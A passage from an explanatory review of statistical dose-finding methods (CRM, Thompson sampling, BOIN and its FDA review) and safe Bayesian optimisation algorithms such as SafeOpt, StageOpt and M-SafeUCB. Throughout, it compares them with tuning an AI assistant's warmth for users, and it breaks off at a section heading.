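
### Can people see what it will do next?

In a literature review, Love and colleagues found that clinicians often call these designs a black box. Someone has to run a statistical analysis after each cohort, and the numbers in the model have no obvious clinical meaning. Clinicians also worry that they can't overrule the result.

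Statisticians can answer the first complaint by working out the decisions in advance. They call the result *dose transition pathways*. Here is one for the running example, without overdose control, if three more people try level 3.

| Complaints among the next three people | New estimate at level 3 | Level for the following cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2 |
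| 3 | 0.43 | 2 |

This table is about as easy to read as the 3+3 table, and a clinician who disliked a row could ask the statistician to change the design before the trial began. Unlike the 3+3 table, it holds only for this history, so the statistician would need a new table after each cohort or a much larger one at the start.

Investigators can overrule the model, and those in the leukaemia trial did. Wheeler and colleagues describe a committee that meets to decide whether to follow it. An AI system that updated its own warmth every few minutes would have no such committee, so its designers would have to write the limits into the software beforehand.

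### Thompson sampling, the bandit version

A harder problem, raised by Oron and Flournoy, is that the method can settle on one level early, which gives the first few people a great deal of influence. In one set of Oron and Hoff's simulations, an average of about 8.5 of 15 cohorts got the right level, but in 14% of trials no more than two did. When they changed only the arrival order of a single set of 32 simulated patients, the results varied almost as much as before. Trials that settled early on one level were no more likely to have found the right one. This could be a serious weakness for an AI product, because the first people to try a feature are often enthusiasts.

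Many supporters of the CRM see settling as a strength because it keeps patients at the dose currently estimated to be best. In bandit terms, the CRM is *greedy* because it never tries an option just to learn about it. Aziz and colleagues propose replacing it with *Thompson sampling*, a bandit algorithm that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. They chose it because, unlike many bandit algorithms, it works just as well when "best" means closest to the target.

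In Thompson sampling, the experimenter draws a value of $b$ at random according to the current weights and gives the next cohort the level that would be right if that value were true. In the running example, the next cohort gets level 2 with probability 0.32, level 3 with probability 0.48 and level 4 with probability 0.20. So the trial has a one-in-five chance of moving up just after two of three people complained. Plain Thompson sampling also allows the trial to skip levels.

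Aziz and colleagues therefore restrict the draw to an *admissible set*. A level is admissible if people have already tried it or it is the next one up, and if its probability of being above the MTD is at most 0.8. This limit is loose, and in the running example level 4's probability is almost exactly 0.8. Under the earlier 25% rule, only levels 1 and 2 would be admissible, and the draw would always give level 2.

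Even the loose limit made a clear difference in their simulations of 36-patient trials. One set of true rates was close to the running example, with 0.30 at the third of six doses and 0.75 at the sixth.

| Design | Trials that found the right dose | Patients given a dose above it | Patients given the highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 61% | 26% | 3% |
| Plain Thompson sampling | 59% | 29% | 10% |
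| Thompson sampling with an admissible set | 52% | 16% | 0.5% |

Across nine sets of true rates, the restricted version found the right dose more often than the CRM in five, but less often by seven to ten percentage points in three of the other four. Its main advantage is that it overdoses fewer people. *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Kojima, 2022) added plain Thompson sampling to two simpler designs, but this didn't improve their accuracy in any of six scenarios, because random draws vary too much with 20 to 40 patients.

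An AI company might have 100,000 users instead of 36, and that changes the case for exploring. Aziz and colleagues prove that, for a version with no skeleton or curve, the expected number of people given a wrong level $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the total $n$. The main term is

$$\frac{\ln n}{\mathrm{kl}(p_k, d_k)},$$

where $d_k$ is 0.30 in the running example and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how hard it is to tell two event rates apart. For level 4, this comes to 68 people when $n$ is 30, which is more than the whole trial and so tells the experimenter nothing. When $n$ is 100,000, it is about 230 people, plus a constant that may be large. Those people would still be getting a level that 45% of users find too much, and the formula puts no limit on how many of them get it before anyone has tried level 3.

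## How does the Bayesian optimal interval design work, and how do the three designs compare?

In the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, the experimenter compares the event rate at the current level with two fixed numbers. If the rate is at or below the lower number, the next cohort gets the next level up. If it is at or above the higher number, the next cohort gets the next level down. Otherwise, the level stays the same. Both numbers follow from the target rate, so the experimenter can print every decision in a table before the trial starts. Liu and Yuan proposed the design in 2015 to combine the simplicity of 3+3 with the accuracy of the continual reassessment method (CRM). Statisticians call it *model-assisted* because the experimenter uses a statistical model to write the table but doesn't have to refit it during the trial.

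### Three possible rates

Liu and Yuan simplified the problem by supposing that the true event rate at the current level could take only three values: the target $\theta$, a rate that is too low, $\theta_1 = 0.6\theta$, and a rate that is too high, $\theta_2 = 1.4\theta$. For a target of 0.30, the right decision is to stay if the rate is 0.30, move up if it is 0.18 and move down if it is 0.42. Investigators can change the default multipliers of 0.6 and 1.4.

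Before seeing any results, the experimenter gives the three rates equal weight. The chance of a wrong decision is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[P(\text{not staying} \mid \theta) + P(\text{not moving up} \mid \theta_1) + P(\text{not moving down} \mid \theta_2)\big],$$

and the aim is to make it as small as possible. With equal weights, this means acting on whichever rate makes the observed result most likely. The calculation for three people is short enough to do by hand.

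| Events among three people | Chance if the rate is 0.18 | Chance if it is 0.30 | Chance if it is 0.42 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.20 | Move up |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.42 | Stay |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.31 | Move down |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | Move down |

For any number of people, suppose $m$ of the $n$ people at the current level have had an event. The experimenter should move up when the low rate explains this at least as well as the target does:

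$$\theta_1^m(1-\theta_1)^{n-m} \ge \theta^m(1-\theta)^{n-m}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into a limit on the observed rate, $m/n \le \lambda_e$. Comparing the high rate with the target in the same way gives $m/n > \lambda_d$ as the condition for moving down. The two boundaries are

$$\lambda_e = \frac{\ln\dfrac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{\theta(1-\theta_1)}{\theta_1(1-\theta)}}, \qquad \lambda_d = \frac{\ln\dfrac{1-\theta}{1-\theta_2}}{\ln\dfrac{\theta_2(1-\theta)}{\theta(1-\theta_2)}}.$$

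For a target of 0.30, $\lambda_e$ is 0.158/0.669, or about 0.236, and $\lambda_d$ is 0.188/0.525, or about 0.359. The number of people cancels out of both formulas, so the same boundaries apply throughout the trial and at every level.

BOIN is optimal only in the sense that it makes as few wrong decisions as possible at each step. Averaged over the three rates, the best possible rule is still wrong 54% of the time with three people at a level and 46% of the time with nine. BOIN relies on later cohorts to correct these mistakes.

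### The decision table

Multiplying the boundaries by the number of people gives the table for a target of 0.30. The counts include everyone who has been given that level, so earlier results still count when the trial returns to it.

| People tried at the level | Move up | Stay | Move down | Move down and eliminate the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 events | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
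| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |

The last column shows the design's overdose control. For each level, the experimenter starts by treating every event rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then updates that belief with the results at that level. If at least three people have tried the level and the probability that its event rate exceeds the target is above 95%, the experimenter permanently removes that level and every higher one. If level 1 is removed, the experimenter ends the trial without choosing a level.

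The table works for any number of people, which helps when some of them drop out. If only four of six patients give usable results, for example, the experimenter moves up after no events, stays after one and moves down after two or more. Yuan, Hess and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*, point out that the table's first row contains the same decisions as 3+3. The designs differ at six people, where two events end a 3+3 trial but BOIN gives the next cohort the same level because 33% is close to the target.

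A BOIN trial usually runs until it reaches its planned size. Kojima (2022), in *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial*, simulated a version that can stop sooner. It estimates the chance that the remaining patients' results would keep the trial at its current dose level, and stops once that chance passes 40%, or 80% at the lowest and highest levels. This version used 23% fewer patients on average, and accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points.

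When the trial ends, the experimenter uses the results from all the levels to choose one. If a higher level shows a lower event rate than the level below it, the experimenter averages the two, a technique called *isotonic regression*. Suppose two of six people complained at level 2 and one of six at level 3. The combined rate is three in twelve, so both levels get an estimate of 25%. The experimenter then picks the level whose estimate is closest to the target. If tied levels are below the target, the experimenter picks the higher one.

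### Three designs, one set of results

In the running example, nobody complained at levels 1 and 2, and two of three people complained at level 3. The rate at level 3 is 0.67, well above 0.359, so the next cohort gets level 2. The probability that level 3's true complaint rate exceeds 0.30 is 92%, just short of the 95% needed to eliminate that level.

| Design | What happens next | Results that decide it |
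|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | The trial stops and selects level 2 | Level 3 only |
| CRM | The next cohort gets level 3 again | All nine people |
| CRM with the 25% overdose limit | The next cohort gets level 2 | All nine people |
| BOIN | The next cohort gets level 2 and the trial can return to level 3 | Level 3 only |

The CRM stays at level 3 because the six people without complaints at lower levels reduce its estimate. BOIN and 3+3 do not use data from those six people at this point.

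Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, think this wastes what investigators already know. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, reply that BOIN uses the other levels indirectly, because a trial only reaches level 3 after good results at level 2. That is true, but once the trial is at level 3, the experimenter makes the same decisions whether the results at level 2 were perfect or barely adequate.

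BOIN differs from 3+3 mainly in that it can recover from an unlucky cohort, such as one where two of the first three people at level 3 complain. The trial then moves down to level 2, where the true complaint rate is 15%. There is a 94% chance that at most one of the next three people complains, which sends the following cohort back to level 3. The two earlier complaints still count there. If none of the three new people complains (a 34% chance), the total is two in six and the trial stays at level 3. If one complains, it moves down again. If two or more complain (a 22% chance), the experimenter permanently eliminates level 3, even though it is the correct level.

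Yuan and colleagues constructed a 30-patient trial, also with a target of 30%, to show the benefit of returning to a dose. Two of the first three patients at dose 4 had DLTs, so a 3+3 trial would have stopped and selected dose 3. Under BOIN, the investigators gave dose 3 to three more patients, saw no DLTs and returned to dose 4. In the end, 5 of the 17 patients with usable results at dose 4 had DLTs, a rate of 29%, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 10% to 56%. The example favors BOIN because its inventors wrote it, but it shows how much returning to a dose can change the result.

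Liao and colleagues compared the designs on results from an antibody trial with a 33% ceiling on the DLT rate. One of five patients had a DLT at the fifth dose and two of six at the sixth. The 3+3 rule selects the fifth dose, while BOIN stays at the sixth. The investigators used the Bayesian logistic regression model, a relative of the CRM whose curve has two adjustable numbers, and it led them to a dose between the fifth and sixth. Liao and colleagues call the sixth dose too toxic because their own fitted curve put its DLT rate at 35.5%. The whole trial had 17 patients, too few to reliably distinguish 35.5% from 33%.

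### What the FDA approved

In March 2020, Yuan and J. Jack Lee asked the FDA to recognise BOIN as a suitable method for phase I trials. The reviewers checked the mathematics and found mistakes, which they describe in the FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation*. They sent three rounds of comments, and the applicants revised the derivation each time.

One mistake concerned the boundary for lowering the dose. Liu and Yuan's formula for the chance of a wrong decision worked only when the boundary times the number of patients was a whole number, which it almost never is. When the reviewers tried a target of 0.25 with three patients, the 2015 paper's boundary was 0.298, but its formula gave the fewest errors with a boundary between one third and two thirds. The applicants corrected the formula and kept the same boundaries, but changed the rule so that investigators lower the dose only when the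 observed rate is above the boundary, not when it equals it.

A more serious problem appears when investigators give the three possible rates unequal weights. In one of the reviewers' examples, again with a target of 0.25 and three patients, the weights were 0.25 for on target, 0.45 for too low and 0.30 for too high. Under the formulas, investigators then had to raise the dose at any observed rate up to 0.505 and lower it at any rate of 0.172 or more. After one DLT in three patients, a rate of 0.33, they would have had to do both. Equal weights prevent this because the lower boundary then always falls below the target and the upper one above it.

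The FDA's *Determination Letter*, signed in December 2021, therefore finds BOIN "fit-for-purpose" only in its revised form, with equal weights and with three single rates as the hypotheses. The letter leaves out Liu and Yuan's "global" version, which uses ranges of rates. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* points out that the finding also doesn't cover BOIN12, a later version that also weighs benefit. The FDA asked the applicants to publish a correction and to check that their software matched it. The mistakes hadn't affected the simulations in the application, since those used equal weights and no observed rate fell exactly on a boundary.

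According to the letter, BOIN may also estimate the relationship between dose and toxicity badly if one of its assumptions fails, as could happen with drug combinations, where risk may not rise steadily with dose, or with treatments whose side effects appear late. Both problems could matter for AI systems too. For combinations, *BOIN Designs for Dose Escalation With Selected Dose Combinations* (2026) reports simulations of three adapted versions in ten scenarios. The share of simulated trials that found the correct combination ranged from 0% to 65%, and the share that chose an overly toxic one from 0% to about 50%.

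The FDA said in its letter that BOIN "generally performed well" in the simulations and that other designs may have done so too, but it did not rank BOIN above them.

### How often each design finds the right level

*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* simulates BOIN with a target of 0.30 and true rates of 0.08, 0.19, 0.30, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.64, which are close to those in the running example. We can compare 3+3 with BOIN by applying the formula for passing a level under 3+3 to the same rates.

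| | 3+3 | BOIN |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that select the right dose | 25% | 51% |
| Trials that select a dose above it | 8% | 17% |
| People in the trial, on average | 12 | 36 |
| People given a dose above the right one | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Share of people given a dose above the right one | 15% | 17% |
| Events, on average | 3 | 9 |

BOIN finds the right dose twice as often as the 3+3 rule, but it needs three times as many people and causes three times as many events. Each participant runs about the same risk of an overdose under either design. BOIN recommends too high a dose more often, which matters if thousands of people will get that dose later. The 3+3 rule rarely makes this mistake because it picks too low a dose, or none, in two thirds of trials.

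Zhou, Yuan and Nie (2018) ran the largest comparison in the FDA's review, in *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs*. They simulated 2,000 trials of up to 36 patients on each of 1,000 random toxicity curves, with six doses and a target toxicity rate of 0.25. BOIN and the CRM found the right dose about equally often, beating 3+3 by roughly 15% to 20%. Neither was safer than 3+3 as measured by how often it selected doses with a DLT rate of 33% or more, or by how many patients received those doses. But BOIN had a lower risk of giving at least half the patients in a trial a dose above the MTD.

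Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) and the Bayesian logistic regression model overdosed fewer patients than any of these. But EWOC did only about as well as 3+3 at finding the right dose, and the logistic model did 5% to 10% worse.

Part of the advantage over 3+3 comes from how Zhou and colleagues matched trial sizes. When a 3+3 trial ended early, they gave the selected dose to more patients until the total reached 36, but those patients' results couldn't change the selection. BOIN and CRM selections could use results from all 36 patients. The comparison fairly reflects how investigators use 3+3, since they often add patients at the chosen dose, but it is a less fair test of how well each design uses the same amount of information.

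In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) chose a target of 0.20, which suits 3+3 better. They tested three toxicity curves, and the third dose was the right one in each. Each cell below gives the share of trials that found this dose, then the share of patients who got a higher one.

| True rates just below, at and just above the right dose | 3+3 | BOIN | CRM |
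|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.20, 0.71 | 68%, 18% | 72%, 9% | 76%, 9% |
| 0.06, 0.20, 0.42 | 49%, 23% | 59%, 13% | 74%, 15% |
| 0.09, 0.20, 0.34 | 37%, 24% | 40%, 13% | 54%, 16% |

BOIN's lead over 3+3 shrinks to between three and ten percentage points, even though its trials had 21 or 24 patients and the 3+3 trials averaged 13 to 15. However, BOIN now overdoses a much smaller share of patients because the target is lower. At a target of 0.20, the boundaries fall to 0.157 and 0.238, so a single DLT in three patients moves the next cohort to a lower dose, while 3+3 gives the next three patients the same dose.

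The CRM does clearly better than BOIN on the two flatter curves, but Zhou and colleagues did not find this advantage on average. One possible reason is that the right dose was in the same position in every scenario here. If the CRM's initial guesses happen to suit that position, they help every time, whereas 1,000 random curves will include many that the guesses don't suit.

### Why the choice of scenarios matters

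Anyone who simulates a design has to make up the true rates, and that choice can affect accuracy more than the choice of design. In the table above, each design's accuracy changes by at least 22 percentage points between the first curve and the last. The largest difference between designs on a single curve is 25 points.

Yuan and colleagues explain that the difficulty of finding the right dose depends on its neighbours, because they are the hardest doses to tell apart from it. In the 2025 simulations described earlier, BOIN found the right dose 62% of the time when the neighbouring doses had rates of 0.09 and 0.45, but only 34% of the time when they had rates of 0.20 and 0.35. Most of the mistakes in the second case were small. BOIN selected one of the three doses with rates from 0.20 to 0.35 in 87% of those trials, and few users of an assistant would notice the difference between a level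 that 30% of people find too warm and one that 35% do. The percentage of correct selections counts such a small mistake the same as a disastrous one.

How the designs compare also depends on where the right dose falls in the range tested. Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated versions of BOIN and the CRM that allow for late side effects and add extra patients at lower doses while escalation continues. The BOIN version, which they developed, picked the right dose in 55% of trials on average, compared with 52% for the CRM version, which also overdosed 3.9 more patients per trial. But when the highest dose was the right one, the CRM version picked it in 87% of trials and the BOIN version in 68%, because the CRM version escalates more aggressively. With a few more scenarios like this, the CRM version would have had the higher average accuracy.

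With few levels, the newer designs may have no advantage. Hinsley, in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with three doses and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule was right 46% of the time on average, while the CRM averaged between 36% and 49%, depending on its prior and the cohort size. The best version of the CRM ranged from 28% to 92% across scenarios. An assistant with only three warmth settings would be closer to this case than to the six-dose trials in which the CRM and BOIN do well.

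The people who run these simulations have often helped invent one of the designs being compared. Yuan helped invent BOIN and run the comparison that the FDA reviewed. Liao and colleagues tested seven designs in 15 scenarios and concluded that their own hybrid was the best overall. They also found that the CRM had the best accuracy at a target of 0.20, and that both BOIN and the CRM had a high risk of selecting too high a dose at 0.25 and 0.30. These results may still be right, but a small lead in an inventor's own scenarios is weak evidence that a design is better.

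Lee describes a possible fairer benchmark in which every design would have the same doses, DLT definition, starting dose and patient limit. Each could keep its own rules for changing doses and stopping, but all would have to aim at the same target. Because 3+3 has no adjustable target, any choice of target favours or handicaps it.

The 2025 simulations also suggest that experimenters don't have to choose entirely between BOIN and the CRM. The researchers ran the trials with BOIN's table and fitted a dose-toxicity curve only at the end, in place of isotonic regression. On the rates closest to the running example, an ordinary logistic curve raised the share of correct selections from 51% to 58%. But in five of the eight scenarios, it selected too high a dose more often than isotonic regression did. An experimenter could therefore use a table that everyone can read during the trial and still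 combine the evidence across levels afterwards, though with somewhat more overshooting.

All of these simulated trials had fewer than 100 people. An AI company could enrol thousands, and BOIN's default boundaries would then be too far apart. Suppose an assistant had finely spaced warmth levels with true overshoot rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. All three rates lie between the default boundaries of 0.236 and 0.359, so the trial could settle on any of them and stay there however many users joined. The company could move the boundaries to 0.285 and 0.315 by setting the "too low" and "too high" rates at 0.9 and 1.1 times the target. This would be useless with a cohort of three, because no possible result falls between those boundaries and the level would change every time. With 1,000 people at a level, anything from 285 to 314 complaints would leave the level unchanged.

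## How does safe Bayesian optimisation decide what to try next?

In safe Bayesian optimisation, the experimenter fits a flexible curve to the results so far and tries only settings that the curve predicts will stay on the safe side of a limit, with a margin for error. As results come in, the margin narrows and more settings become available. Engineers mostly use the method to tune machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that applied Bayesian optimisation to real hardware and traces the safe version in robotics to 2016.

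The dose-finding designs described so far need a short list of levels. An assistant might instead have a warmth slider, plus settings for reply length and how often it starts a conversation. If each of the three has 20 values, there are 8,000 combinations, and testing each combination on a cohort of three would take 24,000 people. The experimenter therefore has to learn about many combinations from every result.

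### A curve with a margin for error

Safe Bayesian optimisation usually uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown curve that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. The experimenter first chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how much a result at one setting helps predict the result at another. With most kernels, this drops from a lot to almost nothing as the settings get further apart.

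Suppose users rate their comfort on a scale where 0 is average, and one user rates intensity 3 at 1.0. With a common kernel and some noise in the ratings, the model gives these values.

| Intensity | Estimated comfort | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.31 to 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.82 | −1.08 to 2.18 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.99 | −1.86 to 2.11 |

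The model has almost no information about intensity 5, so its estimate there is close to the average and its uncertainty is nearly as large as before the rating. Unlike the continual reassessment method (CRM), the model doesn't restrict the curve to one family of shapes.

The last column contains the *confidence bounds*. If $\mu(x)$ is the estimate at setting $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ its standard deviation, the bounds are

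$$\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x), \qquad u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x),$$

where the experimenter chooses the multiplier $\beta$. A cautious experimenter treats a setting as safe only if its lower bound is above the comfort limit. With a limit of 0.5, even intensity 3 would fail after one good rating, and before any ratings every setting would fail. The experimenter therefore has to begin with *known-safe starting points*, settings that other evidence has already shown to be acceptable. These are the first members of the *safe set*, the settings that the algorithm currently has enough evidence to treat as safe.

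### SafeOpt, one step at a time

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt. It needs one more number from the experimenter: the steepest rate $L$ at which comfort can change as the setting changes, which mathematicians call a *Lipschitz constant*. A new setting $x'$ is safe if some setting $x$ already in the safe set satisfies

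$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the limit.

Suppose comfort is at least 2.0 at intensity 3, must not fall below 0.5, and can drop by at most 1 point per unit of intensity. Raising the intensity by 1.5 units would lower comfort by at most 1.5 points, leaving at least 0.5. Intensities up to 4.5 are therefore safe, although nobody has tried anything above 3.

The experimenter then looks within the safe set for two kinds of setting. *Potential maximisers* might be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set. *Expanders* might enlarge the safe set, because a result as good as their upper bound would show that some new setting is safe. SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which everything up to 3 is known to be safe from the start.

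| Intensity | Bounds on comfort | Might be the best? | Highest intensity it might make safe | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 to 1.9 | No | 3.4 (already safe) | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 to 2.6 | Yes | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 to 2.7 | Yes | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 to 2.8 | Yes | 6.8 | 2.3 |

The next person gets 4.5, the edge of the safe set. Choosing the edge is typical because uncertainty is usually greatest far from the settings people have already tried. A clinical investigator would probably find the jump from 3 to 4.5 alarming, but the slope assumption permits it.

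Suppose true comfort is 2.3 at intensity 3 and falls by 0.4 per unit after that, and that repeated trials at each new edge bring the lower bound to within 0.3 of the truth. The edge of the safe set then moves from 4.5 to 5.4, then to 5.9 and 6.3. The steps keep shrinking and the edge never passes 6.75, even though comfort stays above the limit until 7.5. More precise measurement would close most of this gap. If the experimenter set $L$ at 3, the edge would move only to 3.5 at first. Setting $L$ at 0.25, below the true slope, would lead the experimenter to immediately declare everything up to 9 safe, even though true comfort at 9 is −0.1.

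To avoid guessing a slope, the experimenter can drop $L$ and call a setting safe whenever its own lower bound is above the limit. Sui and colleagues suggest this, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) bases its method on it. Safety then depends entirely on the kernel, which is also a guess about how quickly comfort can change.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on people's preferences by replaying film ratings from a database of 943 people and 1,682 films. Films don't lie on a scale of intensity, so they used other people's ratings to work out which films were similar. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the person had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one person, who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score, SafeOpt first recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the person had rated above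 that average. An ordinary bandit algorithm with no safety rule recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the person had rated below average, within its first four recommendations. Across the test, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the experimenter chooses in advance, SafeOpt both tries only safe settings and, after enough trials, finds one within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best it can reach. The number of trials needed at least quadruples when $\varepsilon$ is halved, and it also grows with the number of reachable settings.

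The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The starting points really are safe.
- Comfort never changes faster than $L$.
- The curve is smooth in the way the kernel implies, and the experimenter knows a limit on how much it can vary.
- The noise in the ratings averages out to zero and stays within known bounds.

The proof of safety also holds only if the margin for error is wide enough. Under the 2015 formula, with a 5% allowance for failure, the multiplier $\beta$ exceeds 360 after 100 trials, even on the favourable assumption that the trials can reveal little about the curve. With bounds 360 standard deviations wide, a trial of ordinary size would never leave its starting points. A later formula gives about 4 in a comparable case. Researchers usually pick a fixed number by hand, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) warns that this leaves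 the guarantees with little practical meaning.

SafeOpt's guarantee also covers only the settings it can reach. Suppose users like a reserved assistant and a very warm one but find everything in between unsettling. If comfort in the middle range falls below the limit, SafeOpt will never cross that range and will settle on the best reserved setting. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) offers a way to find the best setting overall, but it needs a larger and more informative set of starting points, which may not be available. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adds that badly chosen starting points and cautious tuning can confine the search to a small region even without such a gap.

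In the 2015 paper, SafeOpt stops when every remaining candidate's bounds are less than $\varepsilon$ apart. This rule guarantees only a setting close to the best reachable one. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) object in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* that SafeOpt has no stopping rule that guarantees the best setting. They are right about the best setting overall.

### StageOpt: find the safe region, then look for the best setting

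In the basic version of SafeOpt, one score measures both how good a setting is and whether it is safe, but these can be very different. A user may find a very warm assistant tolerable and still prefer a cooler one. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) therefore fit separate curves for safety and *utility* (how good the setting is) in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, StageOpt, uses the curves one after the other.

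In the first stage, the experimenter ignores utility and repeatedly tries the most uncertain expander. This stage ends when the bounds on all the expanders are narrow enough, or after a fixed number of trials. In the second stage, the experimenter stays inside the safe region and tries whichever setting has the highest upper bound on utility. A setting can have a high upper bound because it looks good or because little is known about it, so the experimenter tests both kinds.

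The first theorem shows that, with high probability, everything the experimenter tries during the expansion stage is safe, and the safe region grows to include every setting within reach, up to an error $\varepsilon$. The second shows that the optimisation stage then finds a setting whose utility is within a chosen error of the best in that region. The assumptions are much the same as SafeOpt's, except that each safety measure has its own known slope limit. Sui and colleagues also assume that people's responses don't change during the experiment.

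In simulations with 30 random pairs of safety and utility curves and ten starting points for each pair, StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The two-stage approach would also simplify an experiment on users, because they could answer questions only about comfort in the first stage and about what they like in the second.

The second stage can also use comparisons, which help when people find it hard to put a number on an experience. The experimenter gives a person two settings in turn and asks which was better. A common model of the answer is

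$$P(\text{prefers } x \text{ to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{f(y) - f(x)}},$$

where $f$ is utility. If $x$ is one point better than $y$, people choose it about 73% of the time.

The experimenter still needs scores to judge safety, because the formula depends only on the difference between two utilities. Raising or lowering both by ten points leaves every answer the same. Someone who prefers warmth 3 to warmth 4 may enjoy both or hate both. An experimenter who collected only comparisons could rank the settings perfectly and still not know which ones were above the comfort limit. The second theorem covers only scored utility, so the version with comparisons has no guarantee of finding the best setting.

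Mapping the safe region first also exposes participants to unnecessary tests. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, even those already known not to contain the best setting. The problem should be worse with StageOpt, whose first stage ignores utility. If users clearly liked level 2 best, StageOpt would still keep trying warmer levels on them until it found the most they could tolerate.

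### M-SafeUCB: when risk rises with one setting

*Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) simplifies the search by assuming, as in dose-finding, that risk never falls as one setting, the *safety variable* $s$, rises from 0 to 1. The other settings, $x$, can affect risk in any smooth way. Clinical trials partly motivated the work, with the drug dose as $s$ and the patient's characteristics as $x$. A setting is now safe if its risk is *below* the limit $h$, so the experimenter checks the upper bound instead of the lower one.

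In the M-SafeUCB algorithm, the experimenter first finds, for each value of $x$, the highest $s$ whose upper bound on risk just meets the limit. They then try the most uncertain of these candidates. Suppose $s$ is an assistant's warmth, $x$ is how many times a day it messages the user, the limit on a risk score is 0.30, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Messages per day | Highest warmth allowed | Estimated risk there | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
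|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The next user gets three messages a day at warmth 0.4. Since all three candidates have upper bounds equal to the limit, the most uncertain one also has the lowest estimated risk, and probably the most room to increase warmth. If a message frequency's upper bound exceeds the limit at every warmth, its candidate is warmth 0. If the bound is below the limit even at full warmth, that frequency needs no more testing.

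M-SafeUCB can reach every safe combination without crossing an unsafe gap. Losalka and Scarlett assume that $s = 0$ is safe for every $x$. Suppose, for example, that warmth 0.7 is safe at six messages a day. By monotonicity, every lower warmth at six messages is at least as safe, so the experimenter can start at 0 and climb to 0.7 without meeting an unsafe level. The experimenter also doesn't need a slope limit or a list of expanders.

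With high probability, M-SafeUCB provably tries only safe settings, and its error in locating the boundary of the safe region shrinks towards zero. Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one doesn't weaken as the number of possible settings grows. Besides monotonicity and a safe zero level, the proof assumes a smooth curve with a known limit on how much it varies, well-behaved noise, and at least one unsafe setting.

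Losalka and Scarlett also prove that the average gap between the limit and the risk people actually face shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm moves participants ever closer to the most they can tolerate. Losalka and Scarlett's suggestion for other goals fits an assistant better, which is to find the safe boundary with M-SafeUCB and then use a second algorithm to search for the best setting inside it. This is essentially StageOpt, and it has the same drawback for people who would have been happy well below the limit.

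The rule closely resembles escalation with overdose control (EWOC). When risk rises with dose, EWOC's usual 25% chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is also the chance that the dose's risk exceeds the target. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, M-SafeUCB would choose the same dose with $\beta$ at about 0.67. Losalka and Scarlett set $\beta$ at 5 in most of their experiments, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 3.5 million. M-SafeUCB is meant to avoid overshooting throughout the experiment, whereas investigators using EWOC accept a fair chance of it each time.

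In a simulated clinical trial, M-SafeUCB found the safe boundary almost exactly in 100 rounds without trying an unsafe dose. SafeOpt and a third algorithm were also safe. But the simulation was very different from a real trial. The experimenter saw the exact toxicity at each dose, whereas investigators usually see only whether a patient had a DLT. The simulation's formula also gave a toxicity of 0.5 at a dose of zero, when the limit was 0.9. The result confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but is a poor guide to how it would perform with 30 patients.

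### Average risk and individual harm

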